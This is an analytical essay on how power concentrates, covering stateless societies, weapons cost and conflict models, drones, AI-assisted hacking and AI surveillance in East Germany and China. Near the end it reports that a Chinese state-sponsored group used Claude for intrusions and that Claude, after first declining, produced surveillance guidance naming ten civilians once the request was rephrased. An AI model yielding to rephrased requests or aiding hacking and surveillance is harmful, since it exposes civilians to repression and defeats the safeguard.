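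Insiders concentrated power in Iceland and parts of Somalia, while outsiders conquered the Tiv and the Plains peoples. Norms and the ability to choose a leader mainly restrain insiders, while distance and poverty mainly deter outsiders. A society can therefore be very good at preventing one kind of collapse and have almost no defence against the other. The Tiv, for example, were good at restraining insiders but not at resisting conquest. Iceland experienced both kinds, because rivalry between insiders helped a foreign king take power.

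Ambitious people can also gather followers by making others depend on them. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how Ndori, who founded a kingdom in Rwanda in the seventeenth century, lent cows to people in return for their support. He also built a permanent army. Nobody had to surrender a formal right. The Icelandic families likewise acquired most chieftaincies legally, through purchase, marriage and inheritance.

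### Why the survivors may mislead

Most stateless societies that lasted long enough to be described were in places where states had little to gain. Iceland was cold, poor and remote, and Zomia was steep and thinly populated. Peoples with equally strong norms may have lived in fertile valleys and lost their independence thousands of years earlier.

Suppose there were once 100 stateless societies, 50 on rich land and 50 on poor land, and that 40 in each group had strong norms against rulers. Kingdoms then conquered 45 of those on rich land and 5 of those on poor land, without regard to their norms. Strong norms made no difference to survival, since 40 of the 50 survivors had them and so did 40 of the 50 conquered societies. Poor land did make a difference. A visitor who saw only the survivors might conclude that norms had saved them, and could discover the real cause only by studying the societies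 that no longer exist.

Those societies are also the hardest to study. Scott points out that states leave ruins, inscriptions and tax records, while scattered and mobile peoples leave little for archaeologists to find. The case histories are therefore good evidence of how a protection worked day by day, but poor evidence of how well it worked against a state that badly wanted the land. The Tiv are a partial exception, because they were numerous and lived in a farmed valley, but the history of their norms before colonial rule is the least certain.

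### What AI could remove or restore

Remote peoples were often free because ruling them cost more than it raised in taxes. If a mountain district costs a government 100 a year to administer and yields 60 in taxes, the government leaves it alone. If AI reduces the cost of officials, translators and patrols to 40, the district becomes worth ruling even though its people are no richer. Roads and helicopters similarly reduced the cost of ruling Zomia. Income from data centres could have the opposite effect, as coltan did in Congo, by giving governments less reason to tax remote districts or provide services there.

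The refuge would be hard to restore, since states now claim nearly all land. In Statecraft's *The James C. Scott Memorial Episode*, an interview with the writer Dan Wang, the host suggests that people may now retreat into digital life instead. Encrypted messages and AI models that run on a person's own computer could hide some work and conversation from officials, but not people themselves, their homes or their food deliveries. Hill farmers could escape a king because they took their whole livelihood with them, whereas most people today depend on power grids, banks and shops that a government can find.

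Choice between providers looks easier to preserve, but Iceland shows that it is easy to mismeasure. The important measures are how many independent owners control the options and whether people can still make a decent living without using any of them. If ten AI assistants all run on one company's models, users can switch among them as often as they like without putting any pressure on that company. Open-weight models offer a stronger form of exit because a company cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded, though that copy would become less useful if the best models moved far ahead of it.

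Privately owned guns kept any one Somali militia from winning the whole country, and Plains hunters had much the same weapons as their police. Both limits on power depended on human fighters, who belonged to clans and families and could change sides. An armed force that relied on machines might keep fighting after its human supporters had left. Cheap automated weapons could also give more people the ability to resist, though Somalia suggests that this may produce many small rulers and a lot of violence.

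Norms like those of the Tiv require people to notice that someone is rising and then to withdraw their cooperation. AI could help them notice, for example by tracing who owns which companies or land. It could also produce convincing false accusations in large numbers, and speeding up the process of pulling people down is dangerous if the norms don't distinguish a tyrant from a successful farmer. Withdrawing cooperation matters only if the person still needs it. The British could ignore Tiv opinion because their soldiers, money and weapons came from elsewhere, and a leader who used AI systems for most of the work might similarly be able to ignore opinion at home.

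The same condition applies to temporary powers. A government might ask for wide authority over AI during an emergency, as the Plains police had authority during the hunt. Setting an end date and rotating the people in charge would copy part of what made the hunters' arrangement work, but the hunters also kept their own horses and weapons throughout. If the emergency authority still controlled the computers, the records and the armed forces when its term ran out, the people who had lent it power might have no practical way to take that power back.

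## Weapons and the size of powers, from cavalry to drones

The Plains hunters could take authority back from their police partly because they owned the same weapons. The English writer George Orwell proposed a general rule of this kind in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan. He argued that an age tends towards despotism when its best weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

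Orwell applied the rule to countries as well as to people. Because rifles were cheap and easy to smuggle, Boers, Ethiopians and Moroccans could fight for their independence, sometimes with success. Later weapons favoured industrial countries. By his count, five states could fight a large-scale war in 1939 and only three in 1945. He thought only three or four countries could make an atomic bomb. He therefore expected two or three super-states that could not conquer one another and whose subjects could no longer revolt.

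The rule makes claims about both the number of powers and how people share power within each. In *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, the American historian Carroll Quigley (1983) argued that the two have separate causes. He thought the size of powers depends mainly on whether attack or defence is stronger. Stronger attack lets rulers force people to obey over wider areas, so powers become larger and fewer, while stronger defence lets people keep refusing orders, so powers shrink.

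Quigley argued that the way people share power inside a state depends on what weapons cost and how hard they are to use. He called a weapon "amateur" if an ordinary man could buy it with a year's savings or less and learn to use it within months, and "specialist" otherwise. In about 1880, a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver cost little more than $100, and no government could get anything better. In about 1100, the best weapons were the armoured knight and the castle, which fewer than one man in a hundred could afford. The table shows each combination of Quigley's two causes, with an example from his chronology.

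| | Cheap, easy weapons | Costly, difficult weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Defence stronger | Many small powers, widely shared (Stone Age bands) | Many small powers, each run by a few (Europe of the castles) |
| Attack stronger | Fewer, larger powers, widely shared (nineteenth-century national states) | Fewer, larger powers, each run by a few (Bronze Age empires) |

Quigley's dates are less convincing than his distinction. He allowed politics to lag behind weapons by as much as a century, and he listed transport and the rising cost of industry among the influences that could distort the pattern, so almost any history would fit it. His more specific claims held up poorly. In his chronology, the West becomes authoritarian from 1934 as weapons grow more expensive, but after 1945 weapons kept getting more expensive while many more countries became democracies.

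### How much an advantage is worth

Economists have a standard formula for how resources turn into victory. If A has resources *a* and B has resources *b*, then:

*chance that A wins* = *a*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ)

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced this formula to study people competing for government favours, and Jack Hirshleifer discussed how well it fits war in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989). The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the conflict, meaning how strongly an advantage in resources turns into victory.

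| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with twice the resources | With ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | 94% | 99.99% |

As *m* rises without limit, the larger side's chance of winning approaches certainty, however small its lead. The result can also represent a share of the prize, so at *m* = 1 a side with twice the other's resources gets two-thirds of the land.

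A defender often does better than an attacker with the same number of weapons. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a version of the formula that gives one side's strength extra weight. Suppose the defender's strength counts four times over, but the attacker has twice the resources. The defender wins 67% of the time at *m* = 1, but only 20% at *m* = 4. An advantage for defence therefore protects small powers only if conflict is not too decisive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no one who had estimated such formulas from real wars, so these numbers only illustrate the reasoning.

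In the standard formula only the ratio counts, so 20 soldiers against 10 have the same chance as 200 against 100. Hirshleifer thought this suited an open battlefield where both sides are well informed. For wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors, he proposed a formula based on the difference between the two sides:

*chance that A wins* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*b* − *a*)))

Here *k* plays a role like *m*'s. If *k* is 0.02, 20 against 10 gives the larger side a 55% chance of winning, and 200 against 100 gives it 88%. A side that does not fight still keeps something, because the winner cannot find and take everything. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, with *k* at 0.04, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first side commits about 66 units and gets 93% of the prize, while the other commits nothing and keeps 7%. The hill villagers of Assam did something similar when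 they left their houses to the king's army and came back to rebuild.

### When rivals can live without a ruler

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer asked when rivals can keep taking and defending resources with no authority to regulate them. He called this condition anarchy and insisted that it is a kind of order. A later edition (Hirshleifer, Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2009) gives the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago and relations between modern states as examples. Each rival divides its effort between producing and fighting. Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive.

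In a simplified case, two rivals spend the same fraction of their income on fighting, and after each round they divide the land in proportion to their strength raised to the power *m*, which measures how decisive fighting is. More land brings more income, and so more strength in the next round. Even the smallest lead keeps growing if *m* is above 1, but the rivals move back towards equality if *m* is below 1. For example, if *m* is 2, a lead of 1.1 to 1 grows to 1.21, then 1.46, and after five rounds it is about 21 to 1. If *m* is 0.5, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2, then 1.41, then 1.19.

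The survival condition can fail even between equals. If two rivals each earn 100 and need 60 to live, but have to spend 50 on fighting to keep up with each other, neither can survive. Anarchy may then give way to a hierarchy, or to what Hirshleifer called "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes what they find as they move, like fish in the open sea.

Poorer rivals also tend to devote a larger share of their resources to fighting. A country with 200 units of resources that devotes a quarter of them to weapons is no stronger than a country with 100 units that devotes half. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) argues that this is why the weaker side often improves its position, and that the richer side pulls ahead only when conflict is decisive enough.

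With more than two rivals, the order of the wars matters too. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) models rulers who can attack any neighbour and who take everything if they win. A ruler with 2 units who attacks one with 1 unit ends up with either 3 or nothing. At *m* = 1 he can expect 2 on average, which is what he already had. At *m* = 4 he can expect 2.8, and at *m* = 0.5 only 1.8. When *m* is above 1, richer rulers therefore gain from war on average, and they gain more by attacking two rivals one after the other than by waiting for one to absorb the other. With three or more kingdoms, everyone then fights until one ruler holds every kingdom that armies can reach.

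When *m* is below 1, a poor ruler gains on average by attacking a rich one, but gains more by letting his opponents merge first. Peace can hold if everyone knows that a single war would set off all the others. It breaks down if one kingdom is so rich that everyone wants to seize it. When Dziubiński and colleagues let rulers capture territory gradually, one ruler came to dominate whether *m* was above or below 1, because growing larger made him safer from total defeat. Low decisiveness alone may therefore not keep powers separate forever.

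The paper's main historical example is the state of Qin, which conquered its Chinese rivals one after another. But in the basic model, the winner gets all of the loser's resources undamaged. This makes conquest look more attractive than it usually is, because real conquerors inherit burned fields and subjects who may rebel.

### Horses and castles

The Mongols built the largest land empire in history using mounted archery, which was cheap on the Eurasian steppe because herders already owned horses and bows and had ridden since childhood. Under Orwell's rule, such a cheap weapon should have given ordinary people a chance and let small peoples stay independent. A weapon's cost also depends on who is buying it and where they live. In western Europe, where horses ate grain that people could have eaten, Quigley estimated that supporting one mounted fighter took more than a hundred peasants. He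 left the empires of the central Asian horsemen out of his chronology, though they are among the strongest evidence against a simple link between cheap weapons and dispersed power.

The Mongols fit his claim that attack makes powers larger, as does Turchin and colleagues' finding that iron and cavalry predicted how large societies became. But fast raiders could also break states apart. In *Castles* (2026), Desierto and Koyama describe how Vikings came up the rivers of Europe while Magyar horsemen struck from the Hungarian plain. A king's army could not be everywhere, so defence fell to whoever was nearby. Desierto and Koyama cite earlier work contrasting Europe with China, where the main threat came from one direction, the steppe, and helped hold the region together because a single ruler could concentrate forces against it.

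The local lords built castles, which were costly and strengthened defence. Quigley's scheme therefore predicts many small powers, each ruled by a few, which roughly describes eleventh-century France. Most scholars have also seen private castles as obstacles to the state. The political scientists Cappelen and Hariri used the crown's share of a territory's castles to trace how rulers gained a monopoly of force.

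Desierto and Koyama argue that private castles made feudal kings stronger. A king ruled through a coalition of barons, who pledged their resources in return for a share in controlling the realm, but he could later break the bargain. Suppose a baron can keep 60 units a year by staying independent, and the king offers him 75 to join. If the king could later cut that to 40, the baron would refuse. But if the baron has a castle from which he could hold on to 70 in a rebellion, the king has little reason to give him less than 70, so the baron can safely join. Because castles limited what the king could take from each baron, he could bring more barons into his coalition.

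A model can show that this was possible but not how often it happened. Cappelen and Hariri's measure can't show how often it happened either, because it tracks who owned the castles, not whether the owners were loyal. The argument does show that the two kinds of concentration can move in opposite directions, since a weapon that made barons harder to coerce could also have made the realm larger. Strong walls also didn't have to belong to private lords. In ninth-century England, King Alfred built and controlled a network of fortified towns to defend against the Vikings.

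### Gunpowder

For most of the Middle Ages, defenders had the advantage in a siege. *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War* dates the reversal to the Hundred Years' War (1337–1453), when gunpowder artillery became able to break walls quickly enough to give attackers the advantage. Mangini and Petroff (2022), in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation*, argue that this pushed small powers in Europe to merge, because cannon made their old walls useless and they could not afford new ones. In an alliance, cities in the interior would leave cities on the border to pay for the defences, whereas a single state could tax them all.

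Larger states also had the advantage of less border to defend relative to their area. A territory 10 kilometres square has 40 kilometres of border, so four separate ones have 160 kilometres to defend. Joined into one square, they have 80.

Money mattered more as war became more expensive. Marginal Revolution's *State capacity and military conflict* (2014) summarizes a model by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth. In their model, when money did little to win wars, the threat of war discouraged rulers from building up their states, since a rival might capture whatever they built. Once money became critical, internally united states invested in collecting taxes, while divided ones stopped competing. On this account, the same guns strengthened some states and eliminated others, depending on how united they already were.

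In Asia, the Ottomans, the Safavids of Persia and the Mughals of India all used gunpowder and ruled very large empires, while Europe stayed divided even though it had gunpowder too. Some small European powers disappeared, but royal marriages did more than cannon to reduce the number of kingdoms before 1648. Engineers designed low, thick fortresses that could withstand bombardment, which returned much of the advantage to defenders who could pay for them. Rivals also combined against any ruler who seemed likely to dominate the continent.

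*Survival of the Weakest* (2022) goes further and argues that cannon kept weaker societies alive. In its model of societies that fight one another, one extractive society can dominate, several extractive societies can balance one another, or several inclusive ones can. Extractive societies win most direct confrontations, so inclusive ones need something that stops stronger rivals from destroying them, and the paper argues that cannon did this. This is nearly the reverse of Mangini and Petroff's account. Both could be partly right if cannon destroyed city-sized powers and then protected middle-sized ones, but then gunpowder favoured neither large powers nor small ones in general.

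Politics may also have shaped weapons. Venetian gun founders who examined Ottoman cannon captured at the battle of Lepanto in 1571 judged them not worth reusing, and by the late seventeenth century most states outside western Europe had fallen behind in firearms. If constant rivalry made European guns better, then Europe's political division was partly a cause of its weapons. *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650* accepts that siege guns and ships armed with guns altered the balance of power, but warns against treating technology as if it determined politics by itself.

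### Rifles and the vote

Nineteenth-century Europe and America are the best evidence for Orwell's rule. Quigley placed the arrival of majority rule in England, western Europe and America between 1830 and 1870, when guns became cheap, reliable and easy to use. Orwell thought muskets made the American and French revolutions possible. Both men were thinking of citizens who could use their guns against the government.

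Who controlled the guns mattered at least as much as what they cost. Prussia trained most of its young men to use rifles, but the state owned the rifles and gave the orders. Until 1918, Prussians voted for their parliament under a system that weighted votes by taxes paid. Russia conscripted millions who had no vote, while Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without conscription. As Age of Revolutions (2026) points out in an essay on guns, historians tend to study defence against foreign enemies separately from policing at home, though states used firearms for both.

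Conscription could also have widened the vote, because a government that needs millions of willing soldiers may have to offer them something in return. This depends on how many people an army needs, not on the price of a rifle. A government could buy very cheap weapons, have a few thousand specialists operate them, and not need to offer the rest of its people anything.

Rifles did not protect small countries reliably either. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, but most of Africa came under European rule in the same years, even though rifles circulated widely there. Europeans could bring in more ammunition and reinforcements and hire local soldiers. Orwell allowed for this when he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

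### Nuclear weapons

Power did not concentrate in the two or three super-states Orwell predicted, though he was right that atomic bombs would be expensive and that the countries that had them would be unable to conquer one another. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and one of them, North Korea, is very poor. The United States did not come to rule the world, even though it was the only nuclear power for four years.

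The formula for conflict does not describe nuclear deterrence well because it assumes the winner collects a prize. Suppose conquering a country is worth 100 to the attacker, but there is only a 5% chance that a surviving missile causes the attacker losses of 5,000. The expected loss is 250, so the attack is not worth making even if victory is certain. Doubling the number of warheads barely changes this. Nuclear weapons are expensive to develop, but even a few can make a country hard to conquer, so they can preserve small powers as well as large ones.

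Within states, nuclear weapons gave very few people enormous destructive power. Orwell expected this to make revolt hopeless, but a leader can hardly use such a weapon on his own cities. The Soviet Union had more than 20,000 warheads when it broke up in 1991. Nuclear-armed states also lost wars to much poorer opponents, as the United States did in Vietnam. Quigley thought the Americans failed because they killed individuals without breaking up the organization that connected them, which the Americans hardly recognized as an organization.

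He also distinguished weapons that destroy from weapons that compel. A policeman can control how much force he uses with a baton, so he can make a prisoner get into a van. Someone with a grenade can kill the prisoner or threaten to, but can't force him into the van if he flatly refuses. An armed group needs both kinds of weapon if it wants to rule people rather than just keep others from ruling them.

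### The price of a drone and the cost of a war

In 1961 Quigley hoped for new weapons "so cheap to obtain and so easy to use" that guerrillas could make weapons of mass destruction futile. He thought such weapons might revive democracy and break up large concentrations of power. The Independent Institute (1983) quotes the passage in a chapter on firearms.

Small drones seem to meet his description. In Ukraine, both armies use drones that a pilot steers into a target by watching video from an onboard camera. Each costs around $500, and a recruit can learn to fly one in weeks. The military analysts Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also estimated that 60% to 80% of these attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 70%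 fail, a hit takes between three and four drones on average and costs about $1,700, far less than a tank worth millions.

But the price of a hit is a small part of the cost of a war. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million of these drones in 2024, which at $500 each cost about $750 million. That was little more than 1% of Ukraine's military spending that year, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at about $65 billion. The rest went on soldiers, artillery, air defence, vehicles and other needs. The $65 billion equalled about a third of the country's economic output and excluded weapons given by allies. Russia spent about $149 billion.

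When weapons get cheaper, strong buyers benefit too. If a drone's price falls by half, a militia with $50,000 can buy 200 instead of 100, and a government with $5 billion can buy 20 million instead of 10 million. The ratio between them stays the same, so the militia's chances don't change under the standard formula. Under Hirshleifer's alternative, which uses the difference instead of the ratio, the militia's chances get worse.

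A low price does help the weak when the older weapon was too expensive for them to buy at all, or when a few weapons are enough for their purpose. A militia with $50,000 could never have bought a bomber, but it can buy a hundred drones. Blocking a road or a strait takes far fewer weapons than governing a province.

The record of armed groups fits this. From late 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea with drones and missiles, and many shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa instead. The Houthis could not have controlled the sea, and they relied heavily on Iran for weapons and parts. Starting in 2021, groups fighting Myanmar's military government built and adapted drones and used them to help capture towns and bases. They lost this advantage after the army bought large numbers of drones, mostly from China, and improved its jamming. The army retook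 several towns in 2025.

Orwell stressed that scores of countries could make a rifle, but most of the motors, batteries and electronics in small drones come from China. A country that assembles drones in hundreds of workshops but gets the parts from one supplier is less independent, because that supplier can control its output. Designs also go out of date within months as each side learns to jam the other, so keeping up takes engineers and steady production as well as a stock of weapons.

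Autonomy, or letting software take over part of the pilot's work, could either disperse power or concentrate it. Both armies in Ukraine have used software that keeps a drone on its target after the pilot loses the signal. This makes drones easier to use, which by Quigley's test makes them more of an amateur weapon. But the number of pilots also limits how many drones an army can use at once. Flying 10,000 drones takes 10,000 pilots if each flies one at a time, but only 100 if each can direct 100, and the limit then becomes how many drones a country can build. An advantage in industry would then turn more directly into an advantage in battle (in the formula, *m* would rise). Armies would also depend less on the number of people willing to fight.

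### When more investment turns the balance

In Ukraine, drones have so far helped to slow ground attacks. They watch the front so closely that troops and vehicles can hardly gather without being seen, and in 2024 Russia took less than 1% of the country. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) offers a reason why such an effect might depend on quantity. In its models of ground invasion and cyberattack, increased investment by both sides in the same kind of weapon favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

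In ground war, equal growth in both armies can shift the advantage from attack to defence. Suppose a border runs for 100 kilometres and one unit can hold one kilometre. If each side has 20 units, the defender has to leave 80 kilometres open, and the attacker can go through a gap. If each side has 100 units, the defender can hold the whole border, and the attacker has to break through.

The model of cyberattack concerns software flaws that let an intruder in. An attacker needs a flaw that the defender has not yet found and fixed. In a simplified version, a program has 10 flaws, and both sides search for them independently and equally hard.

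| Share of flaws that each side finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When both sides search very little for flaws, the attacker seldom finds any. When they search somewhat more, the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed. When both search almost exhaustively, the defender has usually found the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought such effects could help explain the consequences of AI that mainly lets people do more of what they already do, such as searching code.

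The turn towards defence depends on conditions that may not hold. A defender has to fix flaws as well as find them. In the same example, if each side finds 99% of the flaws but the defender fixes only nine in ten of those it finds, about one flaw on average stays open to the attacker. New software also brings new flaws. Drones that can fly hundreds of kilometres to hit a refinery or a power station force the defender to protect a whole country, which takes far more interceptors than protecting a front. The same war can therefore be at the defensive end of the curve along the front and at the offensive end behind it.

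### Hacking and who has it

AI is already good at both attacking and defending computer systems. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair software flaws. The systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, and had succeeded with a few of them. The company estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Models have improved a great deal since then.

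Hacking with AI is both a tyrannical and a democratic weapon by Orwell's rule. Only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, and they can decide who uses them. But once a model exists, using it for a task costs very little, and the finalists in DARPA's contest had to publish their systems for anyone to use. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about three or four months. If the gap is similar for hacking, a leading laboratory and its chosen partners have a few months to find flaws that others cannot.

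How they use those months affects who gains. If a laboratory lets the makers of widely used software search for flaws first, they can fix many before weaker attackers find them. A government with the same access could keep the flaws secret and use them against other countries or its own citizens. Unlike a tank, a stolen or secret flaw may open every computer that runs the same program, and it loses most of its value once somebody notices it and releases a fix.

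A repair protects only those who install it. With a four-month lead, a bank that updates its systems within a week is safe long before an open model can find the flaw. A small hospital or a town's water company that takes a year to update stays exposed for eight months after open models can find it. Large organizations can pay for staff or AI systems to keep everything up to date, but smaller ones may have to hand their systems over to a large provider. Widespread access to the means of attack could therefore leave people dependent on a few companies for protection.

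## What is observed where states use AI for surveillance

A ruler who can outfight his opponents still has to find them, and until recently that took a great deal of labour. Informers had to listen, clerks had to read letters and file reports, and officers had to work out which reports mattered. The Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, probably took this method further than anyone else. In October 1989 it employed about 91,000 people. *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader from Germany's federal archives (the Bundesarchiv), gives a ratio of 180 inhabitants per employee, compared with nearly 600 in the Soviet Union. The Stasi also had about 180,000 informers according to the Bundesarchiv's *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), or 189,000 according to the BStU, the agency that used to keep the Stasi's files. Staff and informers together came to about one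 for every 60 inhabitants.

Few of the Stasi's staff spent their days listening. About a third did administrative, technical or other work outside secret policing. Officers had to choose each informer, check his background, win him over and meet him every few weeks. About 2,000 employees inspected the mail. In Leipzig, machines could steam open and reseal up to 1,000 letters a shift, but the Stasi lacked the staff to open letters at that rate across the country and read them.

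By the late 1980s the Stasi could tap up to 4,000 domestic phone calls at once, but the department responsible had only about 1,000 employees. Monitoring 4,000 calls around the clock, with one listener per call, would have taken 12,000 people working in eight-hour shifts. The Stasi therefore tapped only particular people and numbers. After 1983 it could hardly expand, because the state was running short of money.

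### The tasks AI has taken over

Software largely removes this limit. If transcribing an hour of speech costs 30 cents, transcribing 4,000 lines in constant use for 24 hours costs about $29,000 and needs no human listeners. The table shows how far the same change has gone in other tasks.

| Task | How the Stasi did it | What AI can do | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Informers, opened letters, tapped lines | Gather posts, public records and camera images continuously | Installing cameras, getting access to private systems |
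| Transcribing and translating | Typists and linguists | Turn speech into text and translate it, including dialects | Checking passages that matter |
| Matching | Clerks with card indexes | Link faces, number plates, names and accounts | Settling doubtful matches |
| Summarizing | Officers' reports | Draft a report on someone's contacts, views and whereabouts | Deciding what to ask, catching errors |
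| Flagging | Staff who read for listed signs | Score every person or message | Choosing the signs, investigating the results |
| Acting | Officers who questioned, arrested or harassed | Write messages and run fake accounts | Arresting, guarding, interrogating |

Governments already use AI for several of these tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that between January and July it had stopped operations in which state-linked organizations, contractors and spyware sellers used its model Claude for surveillance. They used Claude to translate, write messages in dialect and help program monitoring tools. One operation automatically reviewed 15 to 30 or more foreign news reports a day. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (anoni.net, 2026) summarizes the report. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen analysed these cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling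 Transnational Repression* (2026) and think AI replaced some of the linguists, analysts and programmers that such work used to require.

The cases show what AI can do for a security service, but not how often services use it or with what results. Anthropic sees only its own users, was unsure who some of them worked for, and did not show that the surveillance had led to any physical attack. Intelligence agencies reveal even less. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that the agencies can probably use AI to map relationships and predict movements, but that they do so almost entirely in secret.

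AI companies can sometimes refuse to help. In one case, Claude declined to write a surveillance report, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten civilians. Another user had built a system that ran entirely on local models, so when Anthropic closed the account, it could not switch off the system. Open-weight models let police forces, as well as citizens, use AI without depending on an AI company.

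Using AI to flag dissidents saves less labour than it seems to. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 16 million are organizing against the government, and a system catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 9,900 organizers and about 160,000 other people, so 94% of its flags are wrong. Officers must then investigate about 170,000 people, or the government must punish many who did nothing. Officials in China have sometimes acted on results that were only uncertain probabilities. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes the police platform that produced them, which reportedly links identity cards to physical characteristics and searches for supposed signs of instability.

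### Protest and facial recognition in China

It is hard to tell whether AI surveillance makes a ruler safer. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with more of it may have more protests even if it works. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to address this problem in *AI-tocracy*, a study of China. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases by police and other security agencies from companies that make facial-recognition software. They compared these purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020, across 344 prefectures (the level of government below a province).

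Unrest led local security agencies to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, its security agencies signed about 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter and bought about 5,500 more cameras. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest.

Something else, such as rapid economic change, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore predicted unrest from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Weather can affect whether people come out to protest, but it has little direct connection with police contracts. This method gave an effect nearly twice as large as the simple estimate. However, it splits the data at random, and across 100 splits the typical result was only about a fifth larger than the simple estimate.

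They then used the weather to test whether the technology worked. If it did, weather that usually brings people out should have raised unrest less where the police had already bought more of the technology. The table gives the unrest their estimates imply, in standard deviations above the level expected in a prefecture with an average amount of the technology and average weather.

| Weather | Average stock of police AI | One standard deviation more AI |
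|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | −0.01 |
| Favourable to unrest (+1) | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very favourable (+2) | 1.84 | 1.37 |

The extra AI reduced the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had bought both software and cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference. AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought also had no clear effect, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than a general interest in new technology.

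The technology seems to have limited surges of unrest more than it lowered the usual level, since it made almost no difference in average weather. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Unlike the weather, AI purchases were not random, so prefectures that bought more AI may also have policed protests better in ways the researchers did not measure. Some protesters may have gone elsewhere or found less visible ways to object. Because the study compares places under the same national government, it cannot show whether that government would have lasted without AI. Beraja and colleagues caution that their findings do not show that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

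A year after buying AI surveillance technology, police departments hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. In Xinjiang, where China detained large numbers of Uyghurs, much stricter control took far more labour. Researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs advertised there in one year starting in 2016. AI may reduce the number of police needed for a given amount of control, but a government can also use it to attempt much more control.

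### Exports to other governments

Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, some of them for ordinary businesses. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are the most likely buyers, and they are especially likely to buy from China after unrest at home. In an earlier version of the study, Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in China's exports of other advanced technologies or in American exports of AI, which suggests that these governments are not simply buying more of everything from China.

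The imports coincided with a broader decline in the buyers' political institutions. Surveillance may have helped leaders weaken courts and elections, or leaders who already intended to weaken them may have bought surveillance systems as part of the same plan. The trade pattern fits both explanations, so it is better evidence of which governments want the technology than of what it does for them. If cameras alone did little in Chinese prefectures, a poorer state without the software or the police to follow up may gain little from buying them.

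### What frightened people hide

In June 1953 a strike by building workers in Berlin grew into a national uprising within two days, and the Stasi had given East Germany's leaders no warning. According to the Bundesarchiv reader, people hide their opinions when a state punishes disagreement, so the state cannot get reliable information either. The Stasi responded by recruiting more informers, because it needed people in bars and at family parties to hear what others really thought. It had at most about 15,000 informers in the early 1950s and about 108,000 by 1962.

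The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less he can tell who supports him. Reading more messages does not solve it. If 60% of people oppose the government and half of them hide it, a system that reads every message perfectly will find 30% opposed. If fear leads nine in ten to hide it, the same system will find 6%. A model trained on such messages will also have few examples of real opposition. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool for autocrats.

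People may hide their views from the government, but modern systems can partly get around this by recording what they do. Someone who praises the government in every message may still carry a phone to a meeting of its critics. A ruler who wants to stop a protest also needs to know only who is organizing it, not what everyone thinks. Hidden views are a more serious problem when he wants to know whether a policy is failing or whether his generals are loyal.

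Successful surveillance could leave the central government less informed. As Beraja and colleagues note, Chinese censors have generally allowed reports of local unrest, and some scholars think the central government learns from them what local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition keeps people from protesting about a corrupt mayor, the mayor gains, but the leaders in Beijing may not hear about the corruption until it is much worse.

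### Separate records and encrypted messages

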